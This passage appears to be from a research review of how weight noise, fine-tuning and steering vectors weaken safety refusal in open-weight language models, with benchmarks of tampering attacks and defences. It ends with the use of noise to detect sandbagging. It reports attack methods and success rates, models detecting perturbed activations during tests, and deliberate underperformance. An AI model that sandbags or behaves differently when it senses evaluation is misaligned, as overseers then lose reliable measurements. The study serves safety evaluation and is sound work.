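In *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen and colleagues compared weight changes of the same length in different directions. With random noise, Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at σ = 0.003, to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. They then used gradient-based optimisation, resetting the length after each step, to find the worst-case direction, the one that lowers a score most for a given length. In Llama, Qwen and Mistral, every score they measured had already reached its lowest level at the smallest worst-case change on their graphs, so the graphs can't show how short a destructive change could be.

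Finally, they took three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, subtracted the original weights from each, and scaled the differences to the same length as the noise. "Benign" fine-tuning used data similar to the original training data, and Qwen's official long-context version served as the example. "Normal" fine-tuning used Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers that differs more from the original data. "Adversarial" fine-tuning trained the model for a few steps on AdvBench's harmful requests.

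| Direction, at equal length | Refusal | Mathematics, coding and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Holds across a basin, then collapses | Hold across basins, then collapse |
| Worst case | Collapses at the smallest step | Collapse at the smallest step |
| Benign fine-tuning | Much as with random noise | Much as with random noise |
| Normal fine-tuning | Narrower basin, sharper decline | Narrower basins, sharper decline |
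| Adversarial fine-tuning | Collapses early | Much as with random noise |

The adversarial direction badly damaged refusal but did about as little harm as random noise to the model's other abilities. This suits an attacker better than a true worst case for all abilities would, because the model stays useful. The abstract more broadly describes adversarial fine-tuning as moving along "nearly worst-case directions" and rapidly degrading the model's capabilities.

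Chen and colleagues also found the same selectivity when the training data contained no harmful requests. They compared two directions computed from programming examples, one from secure code and one from code with hidden security flaws. Earlier research had found that training on the flawed code makes models misbehave in areas far from programming. The basins for MMLU were similarly wide along both directions, but the basin for refusal was much narrower along the flawed-code direction.

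Real fine-tuning also covers very different distances. All but the first and last rows of this table are measured distances between versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Change | Perturbation length |
|---|---|
| Random noise, σ = 0.003 | 262 |
| To the official long-context version | 152 |
| Back to the base model, before instruction training | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, two runs | 3.1 and 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 |
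| Point where the smoothing guarantee below falls to 0.5 | 0.0038 |

The paper gives the noise a length of 251, which is the figure for exactly 7 billion weights. The chat model can largely withstand that noise, but a step about a tenth as long, 26, is enough to undo all of its instruction training, including whatever taught it to refuse. Distance alone is a poor guide to damage, because the long-context version is six times further from the chat model than the base model is, yet its direction is one of the safe ones.

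The AdvBench run moved the weights a distance of 0.071, about 3,700 times less than the noise did. If that whole step lay along one harmful direction, noise at σ = 0.003 would need a draw 24 standard deviations from the mean to move the weights equally far along it. But Chen and colleagues don't report how often the model refused at that distance. Their graph comes from the stretched version of the step, so it shows that the direction is dangerous but not how little movement is enough. An earlier result they cite is better evidence that a small amount of training is enough. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.8% to 88.8%.

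### Does refusal depend on a small part of the model?

If a few directions matter so much, refusal might depend on a small set of weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found early evidence for this in two Llama-2 chat models. They estimated how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and for answering ordinary ones, and picked out those that mattered mainly for refusal. Removing these weights, fewer than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5 (originally 0.58). They also divided each weight matrix into simple components, called ranks, and found that about 2.5% of them were critical to refusal.

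The researchers had to separate the weights behind refusal from those behind general ability. When they removed the weights that scored highest for refusal, without sparing those that ordinary answers also needed, accuracy dropped to about 0.35. When they removed weights at random instead, accuracy had fallen below 0.5 by the time 10% were gone, and safety had declined too. Research on hardware faults is consistent with this sparsity, since changing a handful of bits can be enough to alter a model's behaviour.

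Freezing the weights most important to refusal did not reliably protect it when Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on harmless Alpaca examples. After training on 100 examples, the model complied with 94% of harmful requests. The figure was still 94% when they froze almost half the weights, starting with those most important to refusal, and fell only to 89% when they froze two-thirds. With ten examples, the same protection helped more, cutting the rate from 53% to 23%. Although removing a few weights can disable refusal, fine-tuning can apparently disable it without changing those weights.

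*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) casts further doubt on the idea that safety has its own region. It compared the main directions of weight change in safety training, harmful fine-tuning and useful fine-tuning. If safety had its own region, the directions for safety training and harmful fine-tuning should overlap, because both act on refusal. The strongest overlap was instead between useful and harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that both rely on the same general directions of learning. This is compatible with the pruning results, because a few weights can be critical to refusal in one model even if no set of directions affects refusal alone.

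*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that refusal fails because training disrupts the link between recognising a harmful request and declining it. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, models that had refused nearly all harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The damage was about the same whether the examples were chosen for high conflict with safety training, for low conflict, or at random.

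Their measurements show that sensitivity is concentrated, as the geometry would predict. Among the 64 most sensitive directions in each block of weights, the top one accounted for an average of 49% of the total sensitivity for refusal and 27% for science questions. Much of what the model had learned about refusing also survived the fine-tuning. In the middle and late layers, the signal for refusal words still rose, but the signal for compliance now rose earlier and higher. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the attack success rate without changing any weights.

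The sensitivity of refusal in the final layer rose 11-fold after the fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues treat this rise as a partial cause of the collapse, but it may partly be a consequence. They calculate sensitivity from the gradient of the refusal's probability, which is necessarily small when the model is almost certain to refuse. The measured sensitivity can therefore rise simply because the model has become less certain. Their experiments with activations are stronger causal evidence. They copied the internal state of one version of the model into the other and found that the final layer largely controlled whether the model refused or complied.

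Few directions are harmful, but Springer and colleagues argue that harmless training can still reach one because its path curves. The first step may be almost perpendicular to every direction that matters for refusal, but the gradient changes as the weights move and can bend the path towards those directions. The movement into the sensitive region then grows in proportion to t², where t is training time, and the damage grows in proportion to t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, so a smooth process could look like a sudden failure.

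The t⁴ law applies only to the early part of training, and only if the curve bends towards the sensitive region. Springer and colleagues assume this bending, because measuring it in a large model takes too much computation. They tested a simpler overlap score instead, which measures how far a finished fine-tuning step lies in the sensitive directions. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. With full fine-tuning, the score generally separated the dangerous datasets from the safe ones, with one exception, a set of Alpaca examples selected for their similarity to harmful data. With LoRA there was no clear relationship, which is a serious limitation because LoRA is widely used.

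Yang and colleagues' method for safer fine-tuning penalises any movement away from the alignment direction, the direction in which safety training moved the weights. In tests on Llama-2 with up to 20% harmful data, it cut the average share of unsafe replies from 21.5% to 4.1% without loss of accuracy on the new task. They point out that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights almost perpendicular to the alignment direction. This can't be what makes it dangerous, because random noise is also almost perpendicular to that direction, and moderate noise does little harm. The penalty may work partly by keeping the whole fine-tuning step short.

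### A guarantee that covers every direction

A noise test can, in principle, support a guarantee against deliberate changes too. Chen and colleagues derive one by randomized smoothing, a technique that other researchers developed to protect image classifiers from doctored images. The guarantee concerns a "smoothed" score, which is the average score of many copies of a model, each with fresh noise in its weights. If the original model has a smoothed score of p, and fine-tuning then moves its weights by a distance D in any direction, the new smoothed score is at least

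Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation.

The formula comes from the worst possible case, in which a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of fine-tuning separates weights that give perfect refusal from weights that give none. If 90% of the noisy copies are on the safe side, the boundary must be 1.28σ from the original weights, because Φ(1.28) ≈ 0.9. Fine-tuning moves the weights, and the noisy copies centred on them, towards the boundary. After a distance of 1.28σ, the weights reach the boundary and only half the copies are still on the safe side. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula because only the distance along this one direction matters.

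Chen and colleagues estimate that Qwen2.5-7B has a smoothed refusal score of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. The guarantee then shrinks as follows.

| Distance moved, D | D/σ | Guaranteed smoothed score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.002 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 0.00384 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 3.33 | 0.02 |

The guarantee drops to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.0038, roughly 1/68,000 of the noise's length. The paper lists 0.01 as the radius of the guaranteed region, but with p = 0.9 its own formula guarantees almost nothing at that distance.

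The theorem holds for any fine-tuning method and any training data, malicious or not, but every fine-tuning run in the table of distances goes well beyond the guaranteed region. Even the AdvBench run goes 18 times too far. The theorem is uninformative beyond that region, since real landscapes needn't have a cliff in the worst possible place, and the long-context version of Qwen moved 152 without leaving its basins. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model. Someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it has no reason to add noise afterwards, and the theorem sets no minimum for the model's score without noise.

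Widening the basin would extend the guarantee in direct proportion, which is one reason Chen and colleagues want to do it. But to cover even the longer Alpaca run, σ would have to be about 2.5, which is over 800 times its present value and far larger than the weights.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their noise-trained GPT-2 model and an ordinary one on Alpaca. Loss on the original web text rose from 2.94 to 3.49 for the ordinary model, but only from 2.97 to 3.37 for the noise-trained one. They conjecture that benign fine-tuning does no more harm than random noise, because its purpose is to improve the model. This is plausible for data that resemble the original training set, but not for all harmless data, since moving the weights in the Alpaca fine-tuning direction did more harm than random noise in their own comparison.

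They also argue that larger models should resist fine-tuning better because their basins are wider. Direct tests of tampering have not supported this prediction.

### Tampering with 21 open-weight models

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench because researchers had been testing defences against different attacks, with different measures, and often with settings that no determined attacker would accept. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some were base models and others had been trained further to follow instructions. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

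Hossain and colleagues tampered with each model in nine ways. Two attacks trained the model on harmless data, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA, to represent accidents. Six used harmful data; these included training on data in several languages and three forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak techniques. The ninth perturbed the model's activations, not its weights. For each combination of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 configurations. The researchers excluded those that reduced general ability too much and reported the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest. The full search took 7,560 trials.

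At least one attack worked well on each model, with every worst-case score above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst-case score was between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the models, with an average score of 0.84, but plain harmful fine-tuning was almost as effective, scoring 0.82 with full fine-tuning and 0.81 with LoRA. The attack on activations was comparatively weak against the larger models. Some of the harm was present before tampering, as Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 unmodified.

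Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness, with little loss of ability. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average harmfulness score was 0.35 over the two attacks that used harmless data and 0.85 over the malicious ones. These figures come from the most harmful of 40 configurations, so 0.35 is the worst case tested for a developer who means no harm, not a typical result.

After tampering, instruction-trained Qwen3 models were usually less harmful than their base versions. Qwen3-4B, for example, had an average malicious score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base model. The pattern was reversed in the Llama 3 family, where the instruction-trained versions were more harmful, most clearly at 1 billion parameters. Scores from a second grading model were generally lower but showed the same contrast between the families.

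A lower StrongREJECT score after tampering can mean a sturdier safeguard or just a less capable model, because the score combines refusals with how specific and convincing the answers are. After tampering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its base model both refused about 10% of the time, but the instruction-trained version gave slightly more specific and convincing answers because its training had made it better at answering any request. Qwen3-4B kept more of its refusals than its base model, 15% compared with 9%, and also gave weaker harmful answers. Very small models looked more resistant mainly because their answers were poor.

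Larger models were no safer. In searches of 30 trials each, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after harmful LoRA fine-tuning, while the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families scored 0.81 and 0.83. Under jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.89. Hossain and colleagues call these checks preliminary, and larger models may score higher partly because they write better answers. Still, the results don't support the idea that a basin wide enough to withstand more random noise also protects a model against deliberate fine-tuning.

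### How the defences fared

Only two of the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct showed any improvement. CRL, which trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless requests apart, lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made no difference against malicious tampering. TAR simulates tampering attacks during training to help the safeguards withstand them. It reduced the worst-case score by 0.12, and the model refused 38% of the time after malicious tampering, compared with 10% for the undefended version.

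TAR greatly reduced the model's performance even before any attack. The defended model scored 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from formatting, since the model often failed to answer with a letter as instructed, but the score rose only to 0.24 when Hossain and colleagues used a grader that accepted other formats. TamperBench's limit on lost ability doesn't account for this drop, because it compares each tampered model with the same model before tampering.

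The researchers then applied seven defences, including their own versions of CRL and TAR, to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, producing another 21 models to attack. With their inventors' recommended settings, four of the seven defences ended within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average malicious score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, no better than guessing, and malicious tampering still raised the models' average harmfulness to 0.70 or more. The settings or data may be as much at fault as the methods, since ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's mix of data did similar damage without the defence.

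Some of these defences were designed to withstand weaker attacks, so Hossain and colleagues also tested two of them, Booster and a version of TAR, against LoRA fine-tuning with few training steps and only 2% harmful data. This time they tuned the settings of the defence as well as those of the attack. Tuning the defence helped considerably in some cases. Booster's score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The TAR version's score fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In five of six cases, the tuned defence also reduced general ability less than the standard one did.

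This kind of protection could help a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, because the company can limit the training and screen the data. People who download the weights face no such limits. When the researchers returned to full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, every model scored at least 0.82, whether or not they had tuned its defence.

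## What do perturbed activations show that perturbed weights do not?

Perturbing activations can show where in a model, and at what point in a reply, a trained behaviour is vulnerable. Noise in all the weights disturbs every layer and every word, which makes a failure hard to trace to its source. With activations, an evaluator can disturb a single layer while the model processes a single prompt. Such experiments have found layers where refusal is especially weak, and adjustments that look harmless but weaken it further. They have also found that some models can detect noise in their activations, which raises a doubt about the method.

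### How to perturb an activation

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token of the text, every layer receives a list of numbers, adds its own results to the list and passes it on. This running list is known as the residual stream. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, has 64 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers per token. If h is the list at a chosen layer and token position, the evaluator replaces it with

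h + αv,

where v is the perturbation and α its strength. Earlier layers are unaffected. Later layers work from the altered list, and the change can also spread to later tokens, because the model looks back at earlier positions when it processes them.

In the toy model that chooses between "Sorry" and "Sure", the activations are 2 and 1, and the model begins with "Sorry" as long as the first exceeds the second. Adding the vector (−0.6, 0.6) changes them to 1.4 and 1.6, so the model begins with "Sure". If another request produces activations of 4 and 1, the same vector gives 3.4 and 1.6, and the model still begins with "Sorry". An evaluator can therefore choose a different vector for each request. A vector that never varies differs less from a weight change, because adding it at every position is equivalent to adding a constant to the layer's output, which anyone with the weights could make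 permanent.

Evaluators can draw v at random, optimise it to do damage, or use a steering vector. A steering vector is usually the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of examples, such as refusals and acceptances.

### Layers where refusal is weakest

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) perturbed the activations of 12 open-weight models, one layer at a time. They tested every layer of each model on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, which produced 43,200 replies. While the model wrote each reply, they added random noise to the layer's activation, rescaling the noise to match the activation's mean and standard deviation.

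Their probe measures how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. It uses the negative log-likelihood,

NLL = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + …],

where p(y₁) is the probability that the model gives to the first token of its original answer, p(y₂) the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. Suppose a refusal has three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, so the NLL is 0.17. If a perturbation lowers these to 0.60, 0.90 and 0.98, the NLL rises to 0.64, although the model will still refuse more often than not. The probe can therefore detect a weakening refusal before it fails, and it needs no example of a harmful answer. But a higher NLL shows only that the original answer has become less likely. The new answer could be harmful, a differently worded refusal or nonsense, so someone still has to judge the replies.

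When Gu and colleagues did so, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful replies to 41% of requests at its weakest layer, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 45%. The share of requests that drew a harmful reply at one or more layers was higher, at 96% and 89%, but testing many layers gives each request more chances to be counted. The judge, another language model, agreed with human labels on only 79% of a sample of replies. If it wrongly flagged even 10% of safe replies at random, testing 32 layers would produce at least one false alarm for 97% of requests. The figure for the weakest layer is more trustworthy, although it ranged from 42% to 65% when the researchers repeated the Llama test with three random seeds.

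The weakest layer was near the middle in both models, layer 17 of 32 in Llama and 14 of 28 in Qwen. Many requests that succeeded at one layer also succeeded at others, so the weakness spans a range of layers. The gap between the disturbed and undisturbed models' word probabilities also widened with each token of the reply.

As with weights, a chosen direction did more damage than a random one. An optimised perturbation, rescaled in the same way, raised the success rate at the weakest layer from 41% to 82% in Llama and from 45% to 74% in Qwen.

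Gu and colleagues describe these shifts as small, which is doubtful because a vector with the same mean and standard deviation as the activation is exactly as long as the activation. In a weight landscape, a change of that relative length would be α = 1, twice the distance at which the chat models in the VISAGE comparison were completely broken. Models can apparently tolerate a much larger disturbance when it affects only one layer. The experiment shows that refusal can fail while the text stays readable, but it doesn't show that a small shift is enough to cause this.

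In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and colleagues (2025) also found that refusal can weaken while general ability largely survives. Adding Gaussian noise to the activations raised the rate of harmful output by up to 27% but left step-by-step reasoning largely intact. Deeper safety fine-tuning gave no extra protection.

### When noise erases the request

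A model that stops refusing doesn't always give a harmful answer. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, studied models that run the same block of layers several times for each token. They added Gaussian noise to the loop's starting state at the last position of the prompt, and set the noise's length as a multiple of the state's length.

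One of these models, Ouro-1.4B, reads the prompt once and then carries it only in the looping state. Adding noise with the same norm as the state left its answers intact. With noise of twice that norm, it still wrote fluently but refused only 25% of safety-related requests, down from 73%. Of 73 answers that had changed from refusals, only 12 followed the harmful request. Another 24 answered a harmless misreading of the request with one word swapped, and 25 started reasoning but never reached an answer. A search for refusal phrases would have counted most of these as safety failures, although the model had mainly lost track of the question.

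Every model of this design collapsed when the noise was four times as long as the state. Some replies were broken text, and others were fluent passages about mathematics or programming unrelated to the prompt. Olszowiec and colleagues call this "prompt amnesia", because the noise erases the only copy of the prompt but leaves the model able to write. Noise can also increase refusal, as it did at twice the state's length in the two Ouro models trained for reasoning.

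Three other looped models were almost unaffected by noise with fifty times the norm of the state. They receive the prompt again on every pass, and their developers trained them to begin from a random state, so the noise changed something they had learned to ignore. We can learn little from this about the strength of their refusals. One of them, Huginn, refused only 7% of the requests without noise, and the other two had no safety training.

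### Steering vectors that weaken refusal

Developers can use steering vectors to adjust a trained model with little compute, but some adjustments with harmless aims also weaken its refusal of harmful requests. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) computed one vector to reduce needless refusals, using 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a short refusal and a short acceptance. They computed another from requests for replies in JSON, a standard data format.

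The first vector reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero, but raised its rate of harmful replies on HarmBench from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of correctly formatted replies from 61% to 74%, but also raised its rate of harmful replies from 0% to 11.5%. These increases occurred even though nobody had rewritten the harmful requests to get past the safeguards. An automated jailbreak succeeded 77% of the time on the ordinary Llama-2 model, 95% with the first vector added, and 89% with the JSON vector added.

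Xiong and colleagues attribute much of this to the first few words. They compared the steered and unsteered models' probabilities for each token and found the largest difference at the start of the reply. A model that opens with an acceptance, or with the bracket that begins a JSON file, tends to continue that way. Steering also moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. In a two-dimensional plot, about 60% of the harmful requests crossed the line between the two groups. This percentage is only illustrative because the plotting method, t-SNE, distorts distances.

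Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) give a more precise explanation in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. Building on work by Arditi and colleagues, they computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. They then measured how closely steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness each aligned with that direction.

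In the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, this overlap predicted each vector's effect on compliance under a simple jailbreak, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction made the models comply more, and vectors that pointed along it made them comply less. The trait a vector was meant to produce was a poor predictor of its effect on compliance. For example, steering towards coordination with other AI systems made models refuse more. Steering usually changed compliance by less than 15 percentage points on plain harmful requests, but with simple jailbreak templates the changes ranged from a rise of 57 points to a fall of 50. In the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, the overlap had almost no predictive value.

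To test whether the overlap causes the effect, the researchers removed it:

v′ = v − (v · r)r,

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1 and v · r measures how far v extends along it. If v is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which has no component along r. In the five larger models, this reduced the average effect on compliance by only about 15–25%. Overlap is therefore a good way to predict which vectors are dangerous, but it directly accounts for only a small part of the danger. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the part they removed.

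### Steering with a vector from flawed code

Fine-tuning on insecure code can cause broad misbehaviour, which researchers call "emergent misalignment". Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a steering vector could cause it too. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, gave the original and fine-tuned models the same programming prompts, and averaged the differences between their activations. They added this average to the original model's activations at four of its 64 layers while it read the prompt and wrote the next three tokens.

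| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Coherent harmful replies, StrongREJECT | Coherent harmful replies, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 19.8% | 28.7% |
| Original, steered with the insecure-code vector | 23.3% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 9.9% | 15.0% |
| Original, steered with the secure-code vector | 0% | 0% |

HEx-PHI is another collection of harmful requests. The secure-code vector is a useful control because it shows that steering at these layers doesn't always break refusal. But the researchers did not rescale the two vectors to the same length. If the secure-code vector was shorter, some of the difference between their effects may come from strength rather than direction. In a separate test at other layers, even the insecure-code vector had almost no effect at a third of the usual strength.

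Cao and colleagues conclude that steering is generally more dangerous than the fine-tuning it comes from. The difference on Qwen3.5-27B is too small to rely on, since they also report 33.6% on StrongREJECT for what appears to be the same steering set-up that gave the 23.3% above. The evidence is stronger for Llama3.1-8B, where fine-tuning produced 0.6% and steering 20.5%.

The failures covered all 16 categories of request in the two benchmarks, from malware to financial advice. Every request was already harmful, so the results show a broad loss of refusal. The original work on emergent misalignment was more surprising because the models gave hostile or dangerous answers to harmless open-ended questions. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) found a result closer to this one. Their vectors for writing vulnerable code also caused harmful replies to unrelated open-ended questions.

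### Corrupted behaviour or general incoherence?

When Cao and colleagues varied the strength of the insecure-code vector, the rate of coherent harmful replies rose to 37% and then fell to zero. At the highest strength only 4 of 313 replies were coherent, so the zero rate is not evidence that the model was safe. Studies that perturb activations have handled this loss of coherence in different ways.

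| Study | Treatment of incoherent replies | Other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | The judge counted nonsense as safe | Perplexity of the disturbed replies; repeats with other random seeds |
| Olszowiec and colleagues | Separate counts of broken, on-topic and refusing replies | The same prompts with and without noise |
| Xiong and colleagues | The classifier required a reply to be both relevant and harmful | New harmless requests and formatting tasks |
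| Li and colleagues | A separate category for incomprehensible replies | Harmless requests, to count needless refusals |
| Cao and colleagues | Harmful replies counted only if they scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence | A vector computed from secure code |

In Li and colleagues' experiments, a vector that pointed against the refusal direction also reduced refusals of harmless requests, while one that pointed along it sharply increased them. This suggests that steering shifted the models' overall readiness to refuse, since general damage to the models would not explain both results as well.

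Random vectors of the same length are another important control, because Korznikov and colleagues (2025) found that steering with random vectors can also weaken refusal. Before attributing a failure to the meaning of a steering vector, an evaluator has to show that the vector does more harm than a random one of the same length.

### Training against perturbed activations

If perturbed activations expose a weakness, developers can include them in training. Casper, Schulze and colleagues and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues developed this idea for language models in 2024 under the name latent adversarial training. Each training step first searches for the activation change δ, up to a maximum length ε, that does most to raise the model's loss on the desired reply. It then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss with that change in place:

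minimise over θ [ maximum of L(θ, δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

Developers who perturb activations don't need to find the prompts that would cause a failure. A prompt can affect the reply only through the activations, so a model that withstands perturbed activations may also withstand prompts that nobody has tried. Sheshadri and colleagues found that training a model on perturbed activations made its safety behaviour harder to undo by perturbing its inputs or activations.

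Gu and colleagues later tested a simpler version, layer-wise adversarial patch training. It replaces the worst-case search with random perturbations, applied at the layers where earlier attacks had succeeded, and trains the model to give its original safe reply despite them. After 20 training steps, they blended the trained weights with the original ones, using as much of the trained model as they could without lowering accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, by more than 5 points.

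| Model | Harmful replies at the weakest layer | GSM8K accuracy | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Weight given to the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60% → 28% | 76% → 75% | 72% → 68% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36% → 13% | 91% → 87% | 84% → 84% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% → 30% | 82% → 79% | 78% → 78% | 10% |

The training more than halved the rate of harmful replies in the first two models, with modest side effects. It achieved little in the third, probably because the blend kept only a tenth of the change. The weakest layer changed after training in all three models, so a developer who protects one layer has to test the others again. These figures come from random perturbations, the kind used in training. The optimised perturbations, which had nearly doubled the success rate in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, would be a harder test.

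The benefit on other harmful requests varied by model. On the 420 AdvBench requests that the researchers had not used to build their training set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of harmful replies fell from 7.4% to 1.9%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate fell only from 45.5% to 44.5%.

### Can a model tell that its activations have been disturbed?

Perturbation tests usually assume that the model can't detect the perturbation. A model that detects it might behave differently during the test, as might a model that recognises an evaluation prompt. In April 2026, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero, an AI safety organisation, reported in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* that models can detect some perturbations without any training for the task.

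Researchers tested eight open-weight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model read two sentences while the researchers perturbed its activations on one of them, and then it had to say which one. They either added Gaussian noise or applied dropout, which sets a random share of the activations to zero and scales up the rest. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Once the perturbation was strong enough, every model reached about 80% or more, and most reached 100%.

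Fornasiere and colleagues tested whether a perturbation simply makes a model pick the perturbed sentence, whatever the question. They perturbed one of two sentences and asked something unrelated, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always picked the perturbed sentence would be right half the time. Each model had a range of perturbation strengths at which it could locate the perturbation and still answer more than 95% of these simple questions correctly. For most models, the researchers also ruled out the possibility that the model was choosing the less probable sentence.

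In a harder task, the models read only one sentence and had to say whether it had been perturbed. Without a perturbation, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the top of the usable range, most answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 96% for noise. Three of the eight did less well, including Olmo3.1-32B, which rarely reported a perturbation even though it could tell which of two sentences had been perturbed. The noise was not just pushing models towards "yes", because on control questions whose right answer was "no", such as whether an English sentence was in French, no model said "yes" more than 17.1% of the time.

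Two Qwen models could tell dropout from noise to some extent without examples. Qwen3-32B was strongly biased towards the word "dropout" and correctly named noise only 14.5% of the time at the highest strength. With the options renamed "masking" and "jitter", it identified noise 86.7% of the time. None of 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "X" and "Y", produced the same pattern.

These experiments measured only a single word of the models' answers to direct questions about perturbations, so they don't show that a model would notice noise without being asked about it, or change its behaviour in response. But evaluators may not be able to avoid detection simply by keeping the noise weak. Qwen3-32B could locate noise at strengths just above σ = 0.10, and its answers to simple questions held up until 0.22, so noise strong enough to disturb a behaviour may well be detectable. An evaluator could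 ask the detection question at the strength used in the test, and treat the results with more caution if the model answers correctly. The findings may not extend to noise in the weights, which disturbs the whole prompt and leaves no clean text for comparison.

Detecting a perturbation is also different from resisting it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a steering vector and to name the concept it represented. Before this training, the models detected at most 8.1% of vectors. Afterwards, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it had not seen in training and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms when no vector was added. In Gemma 2 9B, however, detection worked only for vectors similar in direction to those used in training, and the model correctly dismissed random noise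 of the same length 94% of the time.

The trained models were easier to steer. When the researchers used vectors to push models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the success rate rose from 21% to 35% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 14% to 40% in Gemma 2 9B. Part of this rise reflects the trained models' greater coherence, because the untrained models often produced garbled text under strong steering, which did not count as the targeted wrong answer. But training also raised Qwen2.5-32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%, even without steering. Training a model under perturbations doesn't automatically make it robust to them. Fonseca Rivera and Africa rewarded correct reports of the disturbance, whereas Gu and colleagues rewarded the original safe reply.

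## Can noise expose abilities that a model is hiding?

Adding noise to a model's weights can raise its test score if something was holding the score down. Researchers have therefore tried to use noise to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. This works well when a model underperforms because its prompt tells it to, but much less reliably when training has built the underperformance into its weights. Researchers also can't tell from a rise alone why the score was low.

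### The hypothesis and the test

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, first posted in 2024 and presented at NeurIPS in 2025) rests on two assumptions. The first is that noise should almost never substantially improve a model that is already doing its best, because random changes to trained weights mostly do damage. The second is that a sandbagging model has both an ability and something that suppresses it. If noise disrupts the suppression before it disrupts the ability, the model's score will rise before it eventually falls.

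The test requires permission to change the weights, but no understanding of what any of them do.

1. Run a benchmark on the unchanged model and record its score, b.
2. Add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.0001 to the weights and run the benchmark again. Repeat with fresh noise at 0.0002, 0.0003 and so on up to 0.01, beyond which the models become incoherent.
3. Carry out this sweep five times, which gives 500 noisy versions of the model.
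4. Find the best score among them, m, and calculate the improvement ratio, φ = m / b.

A rise from 30 correct answers to 60, for example, gives a ratio of 2.

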